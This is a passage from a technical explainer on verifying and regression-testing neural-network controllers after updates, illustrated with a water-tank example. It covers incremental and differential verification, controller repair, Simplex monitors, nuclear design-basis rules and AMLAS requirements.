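| Small photographs | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

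Properties that were hard to prove accounted for most of the time saved. The best result was a drop from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while some easy properties took slightly longer.

IVAN is therefore realistic to use after rounding or light fine-tuning, but probably not after full retraining. Random changes of 10% removed nearly all the benefit. Retraining from a new random seed usually gives each neuron a different role, so the old splits would be a poor guide.

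For updates that change only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues also prove how much the weights can change with the old splits still guaranteed to work. With a single output, as in the tank example, this limit is the old proof's margin divided by the largest combined output of the neurons feeding that layer. The margin is 32 − 30 = 2. The two neurons output at most 1 and 0.5, which combine to √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the weights can change by up to 2 / 1.12, or about 1.79. The update changed one weight by 1, so the old split was certain to work.

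### Reuse within one version

Some methods with similar names reuse work between different questions about the same network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that cannot occur together. In the tank's network, the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive, because the level would have to be below 3.5 metres and above 4. A verifier that finds this conflict while checking levels from 3 to 5 metres can reuse it for any smaller range within those limits.

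This made verification 1.35 times faster for finding how much an image can change before its label changes, and 1.92 times faster for checking properties of a simulated spacecraft docking system.

However, a conflict may no longer hold after an update. If retraining moved the first neuron's threshold from 4 metres to 3.2, the combination that the conflict rules out would occur at 3.4 metres. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip that case and might report that a faulty network is safe. IVAN avoids this error because it keeps only the list of splits and proves each case again. If engineers have many properties to prove about the new version, conflicts learned in one proof can still speed up the next.

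### Bounding the difference between versions

Engineers can use differential verification to try to prove that the new version stays close to the old one, instead of proving a property again. The goal is to show that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in a region, where f is the old network, f′ is the new one and ε is a small number.

Calculating the two output ranges separately gives a loose bound on the change in pump speed. The old speed lies between 20 and 30 litres a second and the new one between 20 and 31, so from the ranges alone the difference could be anything from −10 to 11. Subtracting the formulas first gives y′ − y = max(0, 4 − h), which is between 0 and 1. Since the old speed never exceeds 30, this proves that the new one never exceeds 31.

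Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, apply this idea to whole networks. Their tool pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other version and carries the differences forward layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, it divides the input region and tries again. As a simple check, they tried to prove with several tools that a network gives the same outputs as itself. ReluDiff finished in under a second, while one established verifier was still running after several hours. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413. Ugare and colleagues report that a successor, NeuroDiff, handles larger problems.

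The method requires both networks to have the same structure and is best suited to small changes, such as rounding weights or removing unimportant connections. Retrained networks may disagree strongly on some inputs, as Yan and colleagues' image classifiers did, and then no small ε bounds the difference between their outputs.

A small ε is also weaker evidence for a controller than it looks. The controller from the first tank example would satisfy a bound of one litre a second, even though it overflowed the tank by pumping that much too fast. Like a back-to-back test, the method can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

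### Proofs about a whole run

To prove that the tank never overflows, a verifier needs both the network and a model of the plant. It starts with a range of possible states, calculates every state the system could reach by the controller's next decision, and then repeats the calculation from those states. The exact sets are usually too hard to calculate, so the verifier uses slightly larger ones.

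If the enlarged sets never contain an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model. If they also stop growing, it is safe for an unlimited time, which would rule out the slow drift that one-hour tests missed. If an enlarged set contains an unsafe state, the controller may be unsafe or the calculation may be too coarse, so a proof that fails after an update does not necessarily mean there is a regression.

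### Repair with preservation

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, use such proofs to limit what a repair may break. They divide the possible starting states into small regions. A region counts as verified if a verifier proves that every run starting there succeeds, and as failing if at least one of 100 sampled runs fails. The remaining regions are undecided. They try to repair as many failing regions as possible while keeping every verified region verified.

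Their algorithm makes small random changes to the weights and favours those that increase

average margin of the failing starts + λ · average log(margin of the protected starts)

The margin measures by how much a run meets its requirement and is negative if the run fails. The logarithm drops steeply as a protected run approaches failure, and λ sets its weight. The algorithm also rejects any change that makes a sampled protected run fail. It uses samples during the search because proofs are slow, then runs the verifier again at the end.

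The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. In the other, a version of Mountain Car, the car had to reach the hilltop within 110 seconds. The baseline was the same random search without protection.

| Task and version | Verified | Undecided | Failing | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
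| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Repaired without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 9 |
| Repaired with protection | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 0 |
| Mountain car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Repaired without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 (36.1%) | 29 |
| Repaired with protection | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 (23.5%) | 0 |

Protection cost nothing on the vehicle task, but on the car task it left 66 regions unrepaired that the unprotected search had fixed.

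A region counts as "repaired" if 100 sampled runs succeed. This is weaker than "verified" because, by the 3/n rule, the failure rate in the region could still be about 3%. The repair fixed 730 of the vehicle's regions by this standard, but the number of verified regions rose only from 141 to 173.

The repair method does not protect undecided regions, and the car results suggest that this matters. The repair fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 were failing afterwards. If the published counts are right, ten regions started to fail, even though the method is designed to prevent regressions. All the verified regions passed again, so the ten must have been among the 11 undecided ones.

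The proofs also took a lot of computation for such small controllers. The car's network had two layers of 16 neurons, and verifying one region took an average of 33 minutes on one processor core. One pass over all 900 regions therefore took about 490 core-hours, and each repair requires one pass before it and another after it.

### Patching a few situations

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that adds a patch to the original controller rather than changing its weights. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into small cells and choose one action for each. The patch adds a correction in selected cells and zero in all the others, so the commands in those other cells are unchanged.

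Finding the right cells is difficult because a car that is about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, in which case the mistake happened several steps earlier. When the calculated states reach an unsafe one, ReachECO looks for a different action that would keep the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. It then combines the corrections, which can conflict because each cell allows only one action, and checks the patched controller.

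In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five test controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took about two seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning on the failures with the same information also led to a proof of safety, but changed 97% of the cells. In a spacecraft docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

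In the third task, testing and proof gave different results. A simulated car's controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and then proved the controller safe. Sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired areas, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verifier's calculation was too cautious.

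However, a run that passes through a corrected cell follows a different course after the patch. The proof ensures that the new course meets the stated safety requirement, but a patched car could still arrive late or brake harshly. Kresse and colleagues' tasks involve relatively few state variables, so they name larger systems as their main unsolved problem.

### Where a proof stops

Within its limits, a proof covers the cases that testing misses, including levels that nobody tried and rare combinations that a random search would take years to find. Its value after an update depends on four choices that engineers make before starting the proof.

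One difficulty is defining the region of inputs that a proof should cover. It is easy to describe a water level as a range, but not "every scene containing a stopped school bus". For the image networks in the table, Ugare and colleagues proved that a label stays the same when the pixels of one stored image change slightly. This extends each test case to a small neighbourhood of similar images, but the proofs do not cover scenes that nobody stored.

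A proof also covers only the property it states. The limit of 32 litres a second holds for the tiny network, but the tank could still run dry. A proof that the level stays between 3 and 5 metres would not rule out the nightly dip.

A proof depends just as much on its model of the plant. Lu and colleagues assume that the underwater vehicle's measurement noise is negligible. A proof for the tank would normally assume that the sensor reports the true level. If the sensor froze, the mathematics would still be correct, but the proof would no longer apply to the real tank. A formal proof based on the wrong flow speeds for San Onofre would have been just as misleading as the original calculation.

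Finally, the proof applies only to one set of weights and one way of calculating with them. If engineers verify a network and then round its weights to fit a smaller chip, they have updated the network and need another proof.

### The Simplex arrangement

All these proofs have to be repeated or adapted when the weights change. The Simplex arrangement avoids this because engineers verify a separate, simple controller instead of the learned one. The learned controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor hands control to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

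For the tank, the simple controller could run the pump at full speed until the level recovers. Suppose the level must stay above 4.0 metres, demand never exceeds 40 litres a second, and the pump can deliver more than that but takes ten seconds to start. The monitor checks the level once a second. In the worst case, the learned controller has stopped the pump, and the tank loses 40 litres a second for 11 seconds. That is 440 litres, or 4.4 centimetres of depth, so a takeover at 4.05 metres is early enough.

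This calculation does not use the learned controller's weights, so it remains valid after every retraining, which is a major advantage over the other methods. A regression that would have let the water fall too low causes more takeovers instead, and engineers can compare takeover rates between versions.

In the traditional arrangement, the simple controller stays in charge after a takeover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the learned controller once it is safe to do so, and retrains it during operation on the situations in which it proposed an unsafe action. This could reduce takeovers, but each retraining is an update, and there may be no time to rerun a regression suite. A monitor would catch only regressions that threatened the safety limit.

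The X-62A's filter intervenes less abruptly because it corrects a dangerous command instead of replacing the controller. ReachECO's patches, prepared in advance, make similar corrections but only in situations the verifier has analysed, whereas a filter or monitor responds to the plant's current state.

A monitor works only if its assumptions about the operating envelope still hold. Suppose staff install a new pump that takes 60 seconds to start. After a takeover at 4.05 metres, the tank could now lose 2,440 litres, and the level would fall to about 3.81 metres. The safeguard would then fail even though the network, the monitor and the simple controller were unchanged. A post-modification test would reveal this if it stopped the pump at maximum demand, but not if it only checked whether the monitor switches. The monitor also needs its own level sensor, because a frozen sensor shared with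 the learned controller would disable both.

The simple controller must also have a safe action available. A tank can nearly always take more water for a few minutes, but a car on a freeway has no response that is as dependable. Stopping may be correct when the lane ahead is closed but dangerous in moving traffic, and to distinguish the two situations the monitor would need the same kind of perception whose failures it was meant to guard against.

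## Testing without a documented design basis

The water tank's monitor could take over at 4.05 metres because its designers knew the lowest safe level, the highest demand and the pump's start-up time. Nuclear plants record such figures in their design basis, and regulators expect staff to consult them whenever they modify equipment. Developers of learned controllers rarely have an equivalent, so they must test against another reference.

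### What a design basis gives testers

US nuclear regulations define design bases as the specific functions that equipment must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that designers chose as limits. According to the NRC inspection manual chapter *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), the values can come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of an accident. For the tank, the function is to supply water after a power cut, and the value is the 4.0-metre minimum. Plant operators record their design bases in the final safety analysis report.

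These records give testers an oracle, a way to judge whether a test passed, because a design function includes the conditions under which the equipment must work, such as its response time. They also list events to test for, including normal operation, foreseeable disturbances, accidents, and outside hazards such as floods and earthquakes. Finally, they show the margin. If the tank normally stays at 4.3 metres, staff know they have 3,000 litres to spare.

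Inspectors use the same records to judge a modification. Under NRC's *Plant Modifications* (2021), the procedure for these inspections, they consider whether new equipment will take power that other equipment needs in an accident, and whether a changed response time will disturb another system. They also check that engineers have already analysed something at least as bad as any new way the equipment can fail. For example, the analysis of a power cut covers a new pump that can fail only by stopping, but if the pump can also stick at full speed, someone needs to analyse an overflowing tank.

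Like Zerger, the NRC is wary of reusing an existing test procedure after a modification. It asks inspectors whether the procedure can validate the modification or only confirms that the equipment still runs.

### The US rule on changes

Operators of US plants may make many changes without asking the regulator first. The rule that sets the boundary is 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments", which the NRC Office of the Inspector General reprinted in its 2016 audit. Staff first check whether the change affects the operating limits in the plant's licence or falls under another regulation. They then screen it, which means asking whether it adversely affects a design function. If it does, they write an evaluation. The operator needs a licence amendment before making any change that would:

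- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, that the safety report already covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
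- depart from a method of analysis that the safety report uses to establish the design bases or safety analyses.

The new pump from the Simplex example, which takes 60 seconds to start instead of ten, would not pass the screening, because a slower start affects the tank's ability to hold enough water. The evaluation would show the level falling to 3.81 metres after a takeover, below the limit. Staff could then apply for approval, or raise the takeover level to 4.25 metres to allow for the slower start and evaluate the change again.

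Screening saves a lot of work. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carry out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, which lead to only about five evaluations, and that the rule's criteria lead to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. Screening works because engineers can usually tell which functions a new valve affects. A retrained network may behave differently in any situation, as Schaul and colleagues' game-playing programs did, so a careful reviewer could hardly ever rule out an effect on a design function, and almost every retraining would need the full evaluation.

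The judgement is difficult even with detailed records. Inspectors told the auditors that the industry guidance did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. One inspector with over ten years' experience went back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. But the NRC branch that manages the process considered the guidance the best in existence.

The NRC proposed changes to the rule in July 2026, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains. The changes would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Operators could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating those methods. That programme would be very important, since San Onofre's tube damage followed an error in a calculation method. The public could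 comment on the proposal until 31 August.

### How the records decayed at Millstone

The rule compares a change with what the safety report describes, so it works only if the report is accurate. In October 1993, Northeast Utilities reported to the NRC that Unit 1 of its Millstone plant in Connecticut had operated outside its design bases during refuelling. The issue was how much of the reactor core the plant's staff had moved to the storage pool, compared with what the safety report and an earlier licence application had assumed.

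NRC's *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997) summarises the utility's root-cause analysis, which found that the safety report contained errors and omissions and that staff did not fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents fitted together. It also found that the plant's administrative process would not have kept the safety report accurate even if staff had followed it exactly.

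NRC teams found similar gaps at other plants. Some operators lacked the documents to support their design bases when they made later changes, and both operators and NRC staff had trouble finding the relevant records. Older plants also had less detailed safety reports than newer ones, so 10 CFR 50.59 covered less of their equipment. An operator could therefore face fewer questions about a change because its records were poorer. The NRC's 2021 manual partly addresses this problem by calling for an evaluation if a change to a component not described in the safety report could harm a function that is.

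The NRC concluded that the large majority of its findings on safety reports were of low significance, although special inspections of Northeast Utilities' plants found significant problems. It also began design inspections with outside specialists and budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 of them. Similar records for a learned controller would probably go out of date faster, because developers can update software far more often than a plant replaces its equipment.

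### What a learned controller has instead

A learned controller comes with a reward function or a set of recorded examples, and usually with test results. A tester can see from the tank's reward that the developers wanted a steady level, but cannot work out the 4.0-metre limit or the remaining margin from it. The tester also has no list of accidents that the controller must handle, unless someone wrote one separately. Testers can try to fill these gaps with written requirements, a description of the training data, the previous version of the controller or a reference table.

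### Written safety requirements

Before training a learned component, developers using AMLAS, a method from the University of York, write down what the component must do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency-braking component for cars and lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

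In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and their positions. Developers translate this into requirements they can measure in a camera image. The component might have to locate a person to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across the expected range of lighting.

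Such requirements do not depend on any version of the controller, so tests based on them can reveal a fault that every version shares. AMLAS also requires developers to repeat the deployment stage, including tests of the whole system, each time they update the component.

However, the method does not ensure that the requirements are complete, because it takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that it is very hard to write a credible set of requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one. They call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". For example, a requirement that a car must stop for a school bus does not cover a car that stops and then drives on too early.

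Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They explain that safe behaviour is hard to define for a single situation and action, so testers need to analyse whole sequences of them. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle and required it to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of runs, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of runs.

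| | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached the goal in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. A separate verification team found this weakness because it had written requirements to test against and chose a situation likely to be difficult.

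The example also shows how a test can check something different from the written requirement. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the tests compare it with an average. A vehicle that spent no time in unsafe zones on half its runs and 30 steps on the other half would pass with an average of 15. The tests also leave it uncertain whether the vehicle meets the 60% success requirement. With 602 successes in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. A result of 57.6% in 250 runs does not establish that the true rate is below 60% either.

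Imrie and colleagues also wrote the requirements as formal properties for a verification program. The published version swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first property requires a collision in at least 60% of runs. This is probably a slip in the text, because the reported results make sense. But if engineers entered such a property by mistake, the program would check it as written.

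### A described range of training data

Under AMLAS, developers also specify the data the controller will learn from. For a car that drives at all hours, they might require images taken in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lighting. Engineers can then check whether conditions in use fall within the specified range. If the tank's training data stopped at a demand of 40 litres a second, a demand of 45 should raise a warning. After an update, engineers can also compare the old and new data to see which conditions are no longer covered.

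This check is much weaker inside the range, because the data may cover each variable but omit important combinations. Suppose the tank's level is below 3.2 metres in 1% of the training records and demand is above 35 litres a second in 1%. If the two are independent, they occur together in only one record in 10,000. A month of readings taken once a second would contain about four minutes of this combination, which is probably among the most dangerous.

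The balance of the data also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a system for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Saying only that the data included both sexes would have been true but misleading.

Training data also record what happened, whether or not it should have. If operators used to let the tank fall to 3.5 metres on quiet nights, that dip lies within the described range. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data, and warn that this makes safety hard to assure in rare events such as accidents.

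### The previous version

A back-to-back test compares the new version's behaviour with the old version's, in place of the missing requirements. It works very well for finding changes in behaviour in any situation that engineers can record or simulate. AMLAS also allows developers to use an existing system as a benchmark when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

A regression test that compares an updated controller with its previous version misses any error that both versions share. If the new version corrects an old error, the test flags the correction as a difference, and an engineer with no other way to tell which version is right may undo it.

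Tolerances also let small changes accumulate across updates. Engineers have to ignore small differences because inspecting all the harmless ones would take too much time. Suppose they accept any version whose minimum water level is within 5 centimetres of its predecessor's. Ten updates could lower the minimum from 4.2 to 3.7 metres, and every comparison would pass. Engineers can catch this drift by also comparing each new version with a fixed early one.

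### A reference table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Unusually, its networks have an almost complete specification. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the system's inputs, which include the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft. For each situation, a table gives every possible advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

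The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained networks to approximate it, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains. They divided the table into parts and trained a small network on each. At first, the networks represented some areas poorly. The researchers could find these areas by comparing the networks with the table, and they then adjusted the training. In simulation, the final networks performed as well as the table.

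With a reference table, engineers can look up the right answer for every test. If they retrain a network, they can compare its outputs with the table again, and any disagreement counts as an error even if the old version made the same one.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how to build on this comparison. Engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes and try to confirm that the network and the table agree throughout each one. If they cannot confirm this for a box, they store the table's entries for it in a "safety net", which corrects the network. The combined controller therefore agrees with the table everywhere. Retraining would require a new comparison and probably a new safety net, but the table would still define what the controller should do. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores a way to shrink the table itself.

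Without a safety net, even small disagreements can matter in a closed loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied closed-loop verification to networks for an early version of ACAS Xu and found them unsafe. Good simulation results do not rule out such failures.

The table can also be wrong. Its designers calculated the scores by optimisation, and a network that matches the table perfectly will repeat any mistaken assumption in that calculation. Few other controllers could have such a table. A controller that used a camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels would need one with about 10³⁰ entries.

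The next table applies the four substitutes to faults from the tank examples.

| Substitute | New version lets the tank run low at 30 litres a second | New version reacts badly to a frozen level sensor | Both versions dip to 3.5 metres at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Detects it | Only if someone thought of sensor faults | Only if someone knows the 4.0-metre limit |
| Training-data range | Misses it, because that demand is within the range | Probably misses it, because each frozen reading looks normal | Misses it if the data include such nights |
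| Previous version | Detects it | Only if a test freezes the sensor | Misses it |
| Reference table | Detects it | Misses it if the table assumes a true reading | Only if its designers allowed for power cuts |

Combining several substitutes would help with the frozen sensor, because a back-to-back test can show a difference that prompts someone to write a requirement. The nightly dip is harder to find, because someone has to recover the missing calculation from the tank's dimensions and the plant's need for water.

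### Current rules on updates

Some medical devices can already receive updates that the regulator approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application for the device and describes in it the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

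Like 10 CFR 50.59, this spares the regulator from reviewing every change. But a nuclear operator compares a change with accident analyses, while the manufacturer compares an update with a list of planned changes and tests. A retrained model could fit the plan, pass every test in it and still fail in a situation that the manufacturer did not consider.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires road vehicle manufacturers in countries that apply it to have a certified system for managing software updates. They must assess whether an update affects any system that the authorities have approved and keep records of software versions. These duties help investigators establish what changed, but because they apply to all software, they do not provide an oracle for judging a retrained network's behavior. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and Waymo uses its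 own approval process to decide whether a release is ready.

Aviation rules for machine learning are still in preparation. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the operating envelope and the data requirements. The paper covers only models that do not continue learning in service. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard, AS6983, which was still forthcoming in August 2026 according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Engineers have already matched evidence for the ACAS Xu hybrid to the draft standard's objectives. Most applicants would find this harder because they have no table to serve as a specification.

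In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles and does not replace the existing rules, so a US plant that installed a learned controller would still have to apply 10 CFR 50.59 to it.

### Can requirements and data records serve as a design basis?

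The argument in favour starts with the regulatory definition, which covers functions and limiting values. A requirement to keep the tank above 4.0 metres supplies both. The definition does not require an explanation of how a component works inside, and plant staff can test a relay against its required response time without knowing how the manufacturer built it. AMLAS adds testing by an independent team and a written justification for the training data. Readable logic does not guarantee that engineers will find faults. Turkey Point's engineers could read theirs and still missed the latch fault for three years.

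The objection is that these records do not explain why the controller acts as it does. The University of York, where AMLAS originated, acknowledges in its verification guidance that a lack of explainability can make learned models hard to analyse. Engineers can list the ways a relay might fail: it sticks open, sticks closed or responds late. They have no such list for a retrained driving network, so an inspector could not check that existing analyses bound its new failure modes. Records of the training data do not solve this, because networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on identical data still behaved differently in unfamiliar conditions.

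Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "why". A design basis should explain why a limit has its value, and developers can document this for a learned controller as well as for any other. If the plant's emergency demand rises from 20 to 25 litres a second, the original calculation shows that the minimum level must rise from 4.0 to 4.9 metres. That calculation doesn't use the network's weights. Why the network set a particular pump speed is a separate question, and neither requirements nor data records explain it.

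How much this second explanation matters depends on the rest of the system. The tank's monitor protects against low water whatever the network does, so requirements and limits are enough for that hazard. A driverless car waiting at a school bus has no equally simple safeguard. Testing against written requirements can expose the failures that engineers foresaw, but they have no reliable way to work out the others from the network itself.
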